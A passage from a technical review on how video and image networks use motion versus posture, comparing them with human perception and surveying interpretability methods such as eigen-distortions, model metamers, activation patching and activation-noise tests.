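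One remedy is to measure that evidence directly. If an experimenter can read a network's scores for single frames and finds that $m$ is 0.5, an integrator should get 98% of 16-frame clips right. An observed accuracy of 79% would then rule out full integration.

Another test is to keep the total evidence the same but distribute it differently across frames. Suppose a clip of 16 frames contains a total signal of 3.2, either as 0.2 in every frame or as 3.2 in one randomly chosen frame. The integrator gets 79% right in both cases because its accuracy depends only on the total. The extreme-sample observer gets 62% right when the signal is spread out and 82% when it is concentrated. A few thousand trials with a network would be more than enough to detect this difference.

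The random variation in the scores provides a third test. Plotting a frame's influence against its score can help distinguish the two observers, because the influence should grow smoothly for the integrator and jump near the cut-off for the extreme-sample observer. Averaging the variation separately for each answer, as in a classification image, can show which frames influenced the observer, but it is less useful here because both observers can produce a positive influence at every frame.

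Response times also help in experiments with people, because an extreme score is as likely in the first frame as in any other, while accumulating evidence to a fixed level takes time. A network that processes a whole clip at once has no comparable response time.

Finally, the experimenter should compare 16 different noisy frames with 16 copies of one noisy frame. The copies add no evidence, so neither a deterministic integrator nor an extreme-sample observer should benefit from them. If a network does better with the copies than with a single frame, it may be because it works better with clips of the length it was trained on.

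### People watching scrambled walkers

Many point-light experiments apply the perturbations in the prediction table to people. In *The role of spatial and temporal information in biological motion perception*, Lange and Lappe (2008) showed eight people an artificial walker made of 11 dots. People judged whether it faced left or right in one task, and whether it was walking forwards or backwards in the other. The researchers shuffled the frames, displaced each dot by a fixed random amount, did both, or did neither. The displacement is a form of the frozen position noise described above, since it keeps each dot's path intact but destroys the shape of the body.

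In the facing task, people averaged 98.4% correct across the two conditions with an intact body shape and 50.8% across the two with displaced dots. The intact-shape average includes the shuffled clips, so accuracy on those must have been at least 96.8%. People could judge the facing direction almost perfectly without the correct order of frames. They said they had no clear impression of a person walking in the shuffled clips, but they could still see a human body.

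This is strong evidence that posture is sufficient for the facing task, but it doesn't show how people combined the postures. People might have needed only one clear frame, or they might have added up evidence from many. Lange and Lappe suggest that people might also have merged the frames into one coherent structure before judging it. Accuracy was so close to 100% that any benefit from showing the frames in the correct order would have been hard to see.

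The walking-direction task used the same frames in forward or reverse order, so shuffling them removed all the information about direction and people could only guess. The condition with displaced dots is more informative. It kept the frames in the right order and the motion of every dot correct, but people's accuracy still fell from 99% to about chance. They evidently needed the shape of the body to make sense of the order. This fits the order-of-postures account better than one based on the local motion of separate dots.

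Lange and Lappe had predicted this pattern with a simple model. Its first stage compares each frame with 200 stored postures, 100 for each facing direction, and keeps a running total of how well each direction matches. The second stage checks whether the best-matching postures come in ascending or descending order. The first stage scored 100% in the facing task whenever the body shape was intact and about 50% otherwise. The second scored 87% on intact walkers in the walking-direction task and close to chance in every other condition.

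But the result depends on the walker. Lange and Lappe's artificial figure moves its limbs more symmetrically than a real person does. They cite an experiment by Troje and Westhoff, who used recordings of real walkers and found that people could judge the facing direction above chance even when the dots were displaced. Real feet follow asymmetric paths, so their motion alone can reveal the direction. People may therefore use posture or local motion depending on the display, and a network might do the same.

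### Frame order in trained networks

Han and colleagues ran similar tests on video networks and on 88 people recruited online. The ten actions included sitting down, standing up, throwing and falling. The networks were trained only on ordinary video. The point-light clips showed six dots, at the nose, abdomen, hands and ankles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 10%. Motion Perceiver is Han and colleagues' own flow-based network, and the other three are standard video networks.

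| Observer | Ordinary video | Reversed | Shuffled | Six dots | Six dots, reversed | Six dots, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.0 | 61.8 | 76.0 | 86.3 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Motion Perceiver | 96.5 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 69.0 | 38.7 | 32.7 |
| ResNet3D | 98.6 | 70.5 | 53.1 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 26.7 |
| SlowFast | 98.6 | 62.2 | 22.7 | 55.7 | 35.0 | 24.3 |
| MViT | 99.0 | 68.2 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 32.4 | 20.9 |

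All four networks lost at least 35 points when the frames of ordinary video were shuffled, so none simply picks the best frame or averages over frames. It is less clear that they all lost useful evidence about frame order. SlowFast fell to 22.7% although it still had every colour frame, and people scored 76.0% on the same kind of clip. Much of SlowFast's loss may have come from the sudden jumps between shuffled frames.

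For ordinary video, people did worse with reversed frames than with shuffled ones, while SlowFast did much better with reversed frames. Han and colleagues suggest that reversal changes the meaning of actions such as sitting down. If reversal only made sitting down look like standing up and vice versa, and all ten actions were equally common, an observer that followed the motion perfectly would score 80% on reversed clips. People scored lower, so they probably misread other reversed actions too, or found them ambiguous.

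Han and colleagues also kept four evenly spaced frames from each clip and repeated them to fill the length the networks needed. People still scored 88.0% on ordinary video, but MViT scored 32.4%, lower than its score on shuffled clips. A network that relied on single frames should have scored well on four clear colour pictures in the right order. But the stuttering motion is unlike anything in MViT's training, so this result can't show whether MViT needs smooth motion as evidence or is merely disrupted by its absence.

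An additional training experiment supports the view that order-related features help Motion Perceiver. When Han and colleagues included shuffled and reversed clips in its training, its accuracy at recognising actions from six moving dots fell from 69.0% to 58.3%, while its accuracy on ordinary video fell only from 96.5% to 93.3%. The network apparently got worse at recognising actions from sparse dots because it had learned to tolerate the wrong order.

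### Dots that jump along the limbs

Shuffling disrupts both local motion and the order of postures. To separate them, Han and colleagues used displays in which the dots lie at random places along the limbs instead of at the joints. In the basic version, every dot jumps to a new place on its limb in each frame. No dot follows the movement of a body part long enough to provide a valid motion signal, but the dots together still show the changing posture.

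They also let each dot keep its place on the limb for two or four frames before it jumped. This restores some local motion. The table gives accuracy for displays with eight dots.

| Observer | New place every frame | Every two frames | Every four frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.3 | 69.6 | 74.5 |
| Motion Perceiver | 49.7 | 49.3 | 50.5 |
| MViT | 15.1 | 31.1 | 46.6 |
| I3D | 18.4 | 33.9 | 39.0 |
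| SlowFast | 20.3 | 21.0 | 21.3 |

MViT and I3D improved considerably as the dots stayed in place for longer, as expected if they depend on local motion. Less flicker might also have brought the displays closer to the models' training data. People, however, did best when local motion was weakest, probably because frequent jumps reveal more points along each limb and so show the posture better over several frames. With four dots instead of eight, people's accuracy in the basic version fell to 56.3%, which also suggests that they needed enough points to recover the shape.

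The displays can contain the necessary information even when networks perform poorly on them. Motion Perceiver reached 93% on the jumping dots after training on them directly, and 95% on the six-dot displays after training on those.

### Why point-light failures are hard to interpret

A network can recognise actions from motion in ordinary video and still fail on point-light displays. Han and colleagues showed this with a control in which they trained six standard networks on optical flow alone, drawn as coloured pictures. All six scored above 98% on flow from ordinary test videos, so they could recognise the actions from motion. On flow from six moving dots, five of them scored between 9% and 10%, which is no better than guessing, and MViT scored 30.8%. They did poorly because the flow from a few dots was too unlike the flow from a whole body.

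Small details of a network's design can have a similar effect. Motion Perceiver calculates flow by matching patches between frames, and one constant controls how sharply it favours the best match. Raising this constant from 0.001 to 0.01 left the network's accuracy on ordinary video at about 97% but reduced its six-dot accuracy from 69.0% to 22.2%.

Information about form also helps to determine the flow in Motion Perceiver, because the model matches patches using features from DINO, a network trained on still images. Its success is therefore not evidence for motion alone. When Han and colleagues replaced this flow with flow calculated from pixels and shrunk to the same size, accuracy fell to 12.6% on six dots and to 68.8% on ordinary video. The replacement was worse in general, but the low six-dot score makes it doubtful that motion alone explains the original result.

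Peng, Lee and colleagues had found the same difficulty in an earlier study, *Exploring biological motion perception in two-stream convolutional neural networks*. They trained a network with one stream for still frames, another for optical flow over ten frames, and further layers that combined the two. The training videos showed seven actors performing 15 everyday activities. The network recognised point-light actions poorly until it was trained further on other displays, such as moving skeletons.

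Peng and colleagues also turned the figures upside down, which makes biological motion harder for people to recognise. The networks showed this inversion effect when the overall body shape was present, but not when only local motion could produce it. A separate motion stream was therefore not enough to give these networks a human-like sensitivity to the motion of individual dots. The networks did reproduce some human results for displays with disrupted local motion.

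### Video in which no frame shows the object

One of the networks that Kumar and Giese tested on noise and dot videos is a useful reference point because it is an averaging observer by construction. They took DINOv3, a recent image network, kept its weights fixed, averaged its features across frames, and trained a linear classifier on the result. Because the classifier is linear, averaging the features first gives the same answer as scoring each frame and averaging the scores.

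It scored 80.7% on ordinary video, 24.1% on noise videos and 20.3% on moving dots, where guessing gives 20%. TimeSformer, a standard video network, had almost the same scores on the two appearance-free tests, 24.0% and 20.5%, although it scored 93.9% on ordinary video. This shows that TimeSformer's access to the whole clip gave it little advantage once the appearance cues were gone, though it doesn't prove that TimeSformer averages frames.

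Supplying optical flow did not fully solve the problem either. Two networks with explicit flow inputs, I3D and E2S-X3D, scored 33.7% and 52.4% on noise videos, and 23.0% and 42.1% on moving dots. Kumar and Giese's network did better largely because it filters out incoherent motion. The filter represents the direction of motion at each pixel as an arrow of length 1 and averages the arrows over a nine-by-nine-pixel neighbourhood. The average has a length of 1 if all 81 arrows point the same way, and typically about 0.1 if their directions are random and independent. The filter removes motion wherever this length is below 0.3 and weakens it where the length is slightly higher.

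Removing this filter lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points on noise videos and 31 on moving dots. The filter therefore matters most when flickering background dots compete with the actor's movement.

People did better than every network on these tests, but the comparison is only approximate. Kumar and Giese tested people on 75 clips chosen to be suitably difficult for them, and the networks on all 174. People had already seen the ordinary versions of their clips, and each clip repeated until they answered, for up to 30 seconds.

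### Can video-language models see moving noise?

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that take in video and answer in words. Its benchmark, SpookyBench, contains 451 videos of moving noise that look like random speckle when paused. In 210 of them, the noise inside the letters of a word moves one way and the noise around it moves the other way. Another 184 show the outline of an object the same way. In the remaining 57, which come from films of moving scenes, noise moves within selected depth ranges and stays still elsewhere.

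Six people identified 98% of the contents. Every model scored 0%, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. Upadhyay and colleagues then tested several possible explanations.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower the frame rate for people | 95% correct at 20 frames per second, 59% at 10, 13% at 5 and none at 1 |
| Vary the frame rate for four models from 1 to 30 | 0% throughout |
| Train two models on 400 of the videos | Still 0% on the test videos |
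| Draw the boundaries between differently moving regions onto the frames | 51.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 59.1% for GPT-4o |

Drawing the boundaries is the most informative of these changes. An ordinary optical-flow algorithm found them, so a computer can extract them from the videos. With the outlines drawn, the models could often name the word or object. This suggests that their main problem was extracting the motion, not understanding the question or naming the object. The exception was moving scenes, where the algorithm produced broken outlines and accuracy stayed below 4%.

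The experiments don't establish Upadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that the models' architectures cannot process information that exists only in motion. Training on 400 videos may not have been enough. A model may also lose the motion before its main layers receive it. It might, for example, take only a few frames from the clip, and people also did badly at five frames per second. Or it might shrink each frame, which would blur noise made of blocks one to three pixels wide. Repeating the test with coarser noise and checking which frames reach the model would help distinguish these possibilities.

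The video network V-JEPA 2 and the image network DINOv3 did no better when Upadhyay and colleagues trained them only to detect whether a clip contained foreground noise. Their training loss stayed at about 0.7, close to the 0.69 expected from guessing between two equally likely answers. A network may fail to fit its training examples because it lacks the right mechanism or because preprocessing has already destroyed the signal.

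The zeros are also weak evidence about partial ability, because the models had to name the word or object in a few words and an answer that did not match scored nothing. A two-alternative forced choice could detect a weak ability that free naming misses. The paper also reports an analysis in which word recognition jumps from about 0% to 85.7% once the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 2.5 decibels. Upadhyay and colleagues do not reconcile this with the zeros in their main results, so the zeros may depend on the noise settings.

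The newest video-language models in this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, date from 2025. Kumar and Giese's 2026 results cover more recent image features but only a small set of action-recognition networks. Neither experiment included video-language models released in 2026, so the 0% does not measure the performance of current systems.

### When posture is enough

Networks may neglect motion because everyday actions seldom require it. Farahmandi and Blohm (2026), in *Classifying Daily Activities Needs Posture, Reconstructing Them Needs Motion*, measured how much posture alone reveals about 16 activities, including crawling, walking, jumping jacks and sitting cross-legged. They extracted the three-dimensional positions of 16 joints from videos of 77 people and cut the recordings into 1,385 single movement cycles. They then described the path of each joint coordinate as a sum of polynomials:

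$$x(t) \approx c_0P_0(t) + c_1P_1(t) + c_2P_2(t) + \dots$$

The coefficient $c_0$ is the coordinate's average over the clip, $c_1$ describes a steady drift, and $c_2$ describes a curve. The average posture is 48 numbers, three coordinates for each of 16 joints. A standard classifier using only those numbers identified the activity 95.9% of the time. Adding higher-order terms did not improve its accuracy.

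They also subtracted the average posture from every clip and classified what was left. Accuracy fell substantially and remained lower even with polynomials up to degree nine, though it was well above the 6% expected from guessing. They report 45% accuracy after the subtraction when using only $c_0$, which is puzzling because subtracting the average should make $c_0$ zero in every clip and leave the classifier no information. The strong result from posture alone does not depend on this figure, but the exact drop in accuracy from removing posture is less certain.

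When Farahmandi and Blohm used the averages to rebuild the movements, they got motionless figures. A second description, which combined five smooth patterns of change over time, classified the activities about equally well and also produced recognisable movement. A description therefore didn't have to preserve the movement to classify the activities accurately.

These classifiers worked on joint positions that another program had already extracted, so the results show what information can be decoded from those positions, not which representation people or a video network use. They do show that a network could learn to classify these 16 activities very well without using motion. The average over a clip differs from a single frame because calculating it requires all the frames, although it ignores their order.

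Posture would be less useful for distinguishing other activities. If one clip is an exact reversal of another, both have the same average posture. Reversal changes the sign of $c_1$ and the other odd-numbered coefficients and leaves $c_0$ and the even-numbered ones unchanged. A classifier that uses only the average therefore could not tell the two clips apart, but one that uses $c_1$ could whenever the joints drift steadily in one direction. Training a network on such pairs would encourage it to learn frame order. Testing an existing network on them, with ordinary colour and lighting, would show whether it can already use order, without making the input as unfamiliar as moving dots or noise.

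## Using access to the network's internals

If a network answers "sitting down" to a clip and "standing up" to the same clip in reverse, its answer depends on the order of the frames. The answers alone don't show which activations carry information about that order. An experimenter with access to the network's internals can compute test stimuli from the weights to find which changes in the input affect a layer's activations, or keep the input fixed and change the activations directly.

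### The changes a layer registers most and least

Let $f(x)$ be a layer's activations for an image $x$, and let the Jacobian $J$ be the table of how fast each activation changes with each pixel. A small distortion of size $\alpha$ in a direction $u$ (a pattern of pixel changes whose squares add up to 1) changes the activations by about $\alpha Ju$.

A threshold requires noise, so for a deterministic network the calculation has to assume some. If every activation has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noisy activations $r$ have a log probability of $-\tfrac{1}{2}|r-f(x)|^2$ plus a constant. The derivative of this with respect to the pixels is $J^T(r-f(x))$. The Fisher information matrix is the average of that derivative multiplied by its own transpose. The noise has unit variance and no correlations, so it drops out:

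$$F = J^T\,E\!\left[(r-f(x))(r-f(x))^T\right]J = J^TJ$$

An ideal observer of the noisy activations detects the distortion with

$$d'^2 = \alpha^2\,u^TJ^TJu$$

The eigenvector of $J^TJ$ with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the distortion that changes the layer's response most, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue changes it least. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, d′ reaches 1 when $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{\lambda}$.

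Consider a layer with two units that looks at two pixels:

$$a_1 = \max(0,\,3x_1-3x_2), \qquad a_2 = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$$

For the image (2, 1), both units are active, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}3 & -3\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^TJ = \begin{pmatrix}10 & -8\\ -8 & 10\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 18, for brightening one pixel while darkening the other, and 2, for brightening both. The thresholds are 0.24 and 0.71, so the layer is three times as sensitive to a change in contrast as to a change in overall brightness. For the image (1, 2), the first unit outputs zero and small changes don't affect it, so the eigenvalue for contrast falls from 18 to 0, while the one for brightness stays at 2. Because the most visible distortion of one image can be invisible in its mirror image, the calculation has to be repeated for each image.

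The result also depends on the assumed noise. If the first unit's noise had a standard deviation of 6, its contribution would shrink by a factor of 36. The eigenvalue for contrast in the first image would then be 0.5, and brightness would become the more visible change. The calculation is therefore worth repeating under other plausible noise assumptions.

For a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, $J^TJ$ has about 2.5 billion entries. The experimenter doesn't need to store it, because its product with an image is easy to compute. If the experimenter starts with random noise and repeatedly multiplies it by $J^TJ$ and rescales the result, it converges on the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In the two-pixel case, (1, 0) becomes (10, −8) and then (164, −160), which is already close to the direction of (1, −1). Subtracting the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal and repeating the process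 gives the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, used these distortions to compare VGG16 with human vision. For each of six layers and six photographs, they computed the distortions predicted to be most and least noticeable. Ten people saw each photograph with and without a distortion and chose the version that looked more distorted. The threshold for each distortion was the amount at which they chose correctly 75% of the time. If a layer resembles human vision, the threshold should be much higher for its least noticeable distortion than for its most noticeable one.

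The early layers predicted human sensitivity better than the deeper ones. People generally found the distortions predicted to be least noticeable easier to see when the predictions came from deeper layers, so those layers had become insensitive to changes that people notice.

In a second experiment, computed stimuli revealed a difference between models that an ordinary test had missed. Berardino and colleagues fitted several models to people's ratings of distorted images. On ratings held back from the fitting, the correlation with people was 0.86 for a four-layer convolutional network, 0.84 for a reweighted VGG16, and 0.82 for a simple model of an early stage of the visual system. But when 19 people looked at the extreme distortions, the simple model predicted their thresholds far better than either network did. It had 12 adjustable parameters, compared with 436,908 in the convolutional network.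 The three models had looked similarly good on the ratings because the ratings covered only the kinds of distortion in the dataset.

The same calculation can help compare cues within a network. An experimenter could draw an object with slightly altered depth, draw it again with an equally large change to its surface pattern, and compare $|Ju|$ for the two image changes. If the change in depth barely affects the layer, later layers that depend on it receive little signal from the change. A large effect shows that the layer responds to the change, but not that later layers use it.

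### Different stimuli with the same activations

The Jacobian describes small changes around one image. An experimenter can find large changes that don't affect a layer by searching for metamers, which are different stimuli that produce the same activations. In the two-pixel layer, the images (1, 2) and (0, 3) are metamers because both give activations of 0 and 3.

In 2023, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that recognise objects or spoken words. They recorded a layer's activations $A$ for a natural image or sound, then started from white noise and adjusted it by gradient descent, with the weights fixed, to minimise

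$$\frac{|A-A'|}{|A|}$$

where $A'$ is the layer's response to the adjusted noise. In a feedforward network, matching one layer also matches every layer after it, provided that no connection bypasses the matched layer. In networks with such connections, Feather and colleagues therefore used only the stages where all the branches come together.

Gradient descent can stop before it finds a good match, so a metamer had to pass two checks to be included. Its activations had to match the original's far more closely than the activations of two randomly chosen natural stimuli match each other, and the network had to give the same answer for the metamer as for the original.

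They then asked people to name the metamers. If people and a network ignore the same differences, people should recognise a metamer as the object or word it came from. People usually recognised metamers from early layers, but often could not recognise those from late layers, even though the network still classified them correctly. This happened with convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks trained without labels, and with both images and sound. Changes to the training or architecture made the metamers more recognisable, but people never recognised them as well as the network did.

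Other networks often failed to recognise the same metamers that people failed to recognise. Other networks' accuracy on a network's metamers was a good predictor of people's accuracy. Much of each network's invariance was therefore specific to that network and not required by the task.

Metamers can provide stronger evidence of missing information than a failed probe, because the probe may be too weak to find information that is present. If two clips with different motion produce exactly the same activations in a layer that every path passes through, nothing after that layer can distinguish them. But a metamer that starts as noise is usually unlike any training input. A layer may produce the same activations for a speckled pattern as for a photograph of a dog and still separate every pair of natural photographs that matters for the task.

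### Equal predictions from different sensitivities

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, compared networks with one another in a similar way. They fitted a linear readout to each of 14 pretrained networks to predict brain-scan responses in areas selective for faces, bodies or scenes. All the models predicted responses to new images about equally well.

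The researchers then searched for the small image change that shifted each model's prediction the most. Changes too faint for people to notice could move a prediction from one end of its range to the other, while the same changes with their pixels shuffled had almost no effect. Sensitivity to these changes distinguished the models much better than accuracy did.

A change computed from one standard model usually had little effect on the others. To check whether this held beyond each model's most sensitive direction, McNeal and Ratan Murty compared the 50 strongest directions from each model's Jacobian and found little overlap between standard models. Models built on adversarially trained networks overlapped more, and changes computed from those networks had more effect on other models. These changes also looked meaningful, for example making a picture more or less like a face.

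This is good evidence that equally accurate models can depend on different details of an image. It is weaker evidence that the adversarially trained ones are closer to the brain, because they all shared the ResNet-50 architecture, which could account for some of the overlap. Also, nobody had yet shown the altered images to people in a scanner to test the predicted brain responses.

### Changing the activations directly

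Changing the activations tests more directly whether later layers use the information a layer registers. Suppose a probe finds a direction $v$ in one layer's activations $a$ such that the value $p = v\cdot a$ indicates whether a body is moving up or down. To find out whether the network uses $p$ to tell sitting down from standing up, an experimenter can add noise to $p$, ablate it (replace it with an uninformative constant), or replace it with its value from another clip.

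| Intervention | New activations | Expected result if the network uses $v$ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | $a + \sigma\xi v$ | More confusion between the two actions | Equal noise along directions that vary as much |
| Ablation | $a + (\bar{p} - p)v$ | The two actions become hard to tell apart | The same change along directions that vary as much |
| Replacement | $a + (p' - p)v$ | The answer changes to the other action | A value from another clip of the same action |

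Here $\xi$ is a random number with standard deviation 1, $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ over many clips, and $p'$ is its value in the other clip. The average is a safer constant than zero. If $p$ normally lies between 8 and 12, setting it to zero creates a state that no clip produces, and the network may fail for that reason alone.

Replacement is usually called activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter stores one component's activations from this run and inserts them while the model completes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably helps retrieve the locations of landmarks.

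Replacement, like a cue conflict, lets the experimenter predict a specific wrong answer. A clip and its reversal make an especially good pair because they contain the same frames. For depth, the experimenter could copy the value from another view of an object and check whether the network's distance estimate moves by the predicted amount.

A successful replacement near the output may not show that $v$ encodes upward motion in general, because $v$ there may be little more than the difference between the scores for "standing up" and "sitting down". If $v$ does encode upward motion in general, changing it should also affect pairs of actions that were not used to find it, such as climbing up and climbing down.

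### Noise in every layer

Noise is the least specific of the three interventions, but experimenters can learn from it before they have a direction to test. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) runs the same input through a network many times with the weights fixed, adds independent Gaussian noise after every layer's nonlinear function, and counts how often each answer occurs.

Input noise can produce only some of the states that activation noise can. A small input change $\varepsilon$ changes a layer's activations by about $J\varepsilon$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of those activations with respect to the input, so it can't move them in a direction outside the range of $J$. However, some of the states that activation noise creates could never occur in normal use.

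Ren and colleagues measure an answer's stability by its escape noise, the lowest noise level at which the network gives its usual answer in at most half of runs. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, average escape noise fell steadily as the proportion of random labels in the training data increased. Results with noise added to the input or the weights showed no consistent relation with that proportion.

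In another experiment, they removed all the images of one class and gave its label to half of the images of a second class, so both labels applied to the same kind of image. As activation noise increased, the network gave the first class's label to more images from the second class, as expected if it represents the two classes similarly. Input and weight noise didn't produce this shift consistently.

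The noise contribution to the final scores grows in proportion to $\sigma$, while the rest stays within a fixed limit, so very strong noise determines the answer regardless of the input. Ren and colleagues used this to examine backdoored networks, which are trained to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. Across five types of backdoor and three architectures, these networks gave the chosen answer on the vast majority of very noisy runs, even without the trigger, while ordinary networks spread their answers over many classes. In vision transformers the effect was weaker and partly disappeared at higher noise levels.

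Noise levels are hard to compare between networks. For a unit that outputs $\max(0, z)$, an experimenter could multiply the incoming weights and bias by ten and divide the outgoing weights by ten. The network would produce the same output for every input, but noise of a given size in that unit would have a tenth of the effect, so the escape noise would rise. Scaling the noise to each unit's normal variation avoids this problem.

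Ren and colleagues found that escape noise changed little during training while the networks' confidence grew, so escape noise probably doesn't just reflect larger final scores. This finding doesn't rule out an effect from differences of scale inside the network. APEX also disturbs every direction at once, so a change in its results cannot show that a network uses depth or motion in particular.

### Units that carry a variable without affecting the answer

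Perturbing units that respond to motion may not change a network's answers, even if the network uses motion. To a first approximation, changing the activations by $\delta$ changes an answer's score by $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ contains the score's sensitivity to each activation. If $\delta$ is at right angles to $g$, the score stays the same.

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, prove a related result for a class of recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time. In the simplest case, the network computes with a single internal variable $\kappa$, a weighted average of the activations $r_i$:

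$$\kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i r_i, \qquad \tau\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + \tanh(m_i\kappa + \text{input}_i)$$

The weight $m_i$ determines how unit $i$ responds to $\kappa$, and a probe or a recording detects this response. The weight $n_i$ determines how the unit affects $\kappa$. A unit with a large $m_i$ and $n_i = 0$ follows $\kappa$ closely but has no influence on it.

Now perturb the activations by amounts $\delta_i$ for which $\sum_i n_i\delta_i = 0$. Then $\kappa$ doesn't change, and neither does the tanh term. Subtracting the undisturbed equation from the disturbed one leaves

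$$\tau\frac{d\delta_i}{dt} = -\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i(t) = \delta_i(0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

The disturbance decays to 5% of its initial size after three time constants. This can happen even if every perturbed unit matters. For example, if two units have equal weights $n_i$, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not change $\kappa$.

Dinc and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that remembers two binary values. They added 100 units that were tuned to the remembered values but had no influence on them, then added random connections among all the units. Disturbing the original units changed what the network remembered, but disturbing the added ones did not, despite these connections.

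They had to add these units by hand. In networks trained on a similar task with three values, they found few, if any, units that followed the remembered values without influencing them. Networks trained on richer tasks may contain more such units, but this experiment gives no reason to expect many.

If perturbing a set of tuned units has no effect, the network may still use the variable through other units or another combination of the same ones. One control is to calculate $g\cdot v$ before the experiment to see whether the perturbation could affect the score. Another is to make a change of the same size along $g$. If that also has no effect, the perturbation was probably too small to test anything.

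### Components that compensate

An ablation can also have little effect because other parts of the network compensate for it. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that some normally inactive components of large language models become active when an experimenter ablates an earlier component.

Suppose one component adds 3 points to the score for "sitting down", and a later component adds 2 points only when the first is missing. Ablating the first component then lowers the score by only 1 point. An experimenter who relied on this result alone would greatly underestimate the first component's normal contribution.

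To prevent the compensation, the experimenter can record the later component's activations in an ordinary run and hold them at those values during the ablation. The score then falls by the full 3 points, which measures what the ablated component normally contributes, whereas the fall of 1 point measures the effect of losing it when the network can compensate. Holding activations fixed can create combinations that never occur naturally, so it is best to report both results.

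Another check is to ablate the components separately and together, as in the factorial design for cues. Here, removing the later component alone doesn't change the score, removing the first alone lowers it by 1 point, and removing both lowers it by 3. But the experimenter has to guess which component is the backup, and a large network may have several.

### Replacements that act through an idle pathway

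Replacement can produce the opposite error and make a direction look important when the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The first unit carries $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. In normal operation, the output depends only on the third.

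An experimenter who doesn't know this might copy the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. The network behaves exactly as if the experimenter had replaced its representation of $x$, although the third unit hasn't changed. This happens because the first unit differs between the runs, and copying the component turns part of that difference into activity in the second unit, which was inactive.

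Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain components of the model transmit the order of the two names, while the ordinary units of its eighth layer contribute little.

They searched for a direction carrying this order by training it so that copying the value along it from one sentence to another had the desired effect on the answer. They did this separately in the units of the eighth layer and in the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that later layers take as input. The table shows the percentage by which each replacement reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. At 100% the lead is gone, and a negative value means it grew.

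| Activations copied | Eighth-layer units (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8 | 123.6 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Only the part that affects what follows | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Only the part that does not | 0 | 13.9 |

In the eighth layer, the learned direction had a large effect but copying all the units did not. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, most of the effect disappeared, as it would in the three-unit network. In the residual stream, the part that does affect later layers produced nearly all of the effect. This comparison is good evidence that the eighth-layer direction worked mainly through a pathway that is normally inactive.

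Researchers still disagree about how to describe this result. In the three-unit network, choosing different axes for the hidden activations makes the misleading direction look like the real one. Another description is that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel, and the replacement changes only one of them. Under either description, copying the whole layer shows that its net contribution is normally small.

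*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general reason to compare a part with the whole. It proves that if an experimenter splits a layer's activations into directions at right angles, the effects of copying each one add up, to first order, to the effect of copying everything. So a part can have more effect than the whole only if the rest, taken together, changes the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by +4, the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ by −4, and the third unit by +4. These sum to +4, the effect of replacing the whole hidden state.

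Training can select such a part. In a film-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the last internal state of a small language model, using an objective that kept rewarding larger effects. Copying that direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, directions trained instead to match the effect of replacing the input produced effects close to it. A learned direction that has a larger effect than the whole state is therefore not stronger evidence of a representation.

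The residual-stream results fit this. The trained direction reduced the lead by more than copying everything did (140.7% against 123.6%), and the excess probably comes from the training. Makelov and colleagues also tested a direction they calculated from the model's sensitivity instead of training it on the outcome. It reduced the lead by 111.5%, which supports their view that the residual stream really carries the order of the names.

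### Networks that respond identically to every stimulus

Experiments on the input cannot distinguish two networks that give the same response to every possible stimulus, but changing their activations sometimes can. Armstrong (2024), in *Testing Theories of Computation and Learning in the Visual Cortex*, works this out for linear recurrent networks. For a single unit with input weight $\sigma$, feedback weight $\lambda$ and an added perturbation $b$, the activity settles where $r = \sigma x + \lambda r + b$, which gives

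$$r = \frac{\sigma x + b}{1-\lambda}$$

A unit with $\sigma = 2$ and no feedback settles at $2x$, as does a unit with $\sigma = 1$ and feedback $\lambda = 0.5$. Their settled activity is the same for every stimulus, but a perturbation of 1 raises the first unit's activity by 1 and the second's by 2, because feedback amplifies the perturbation.

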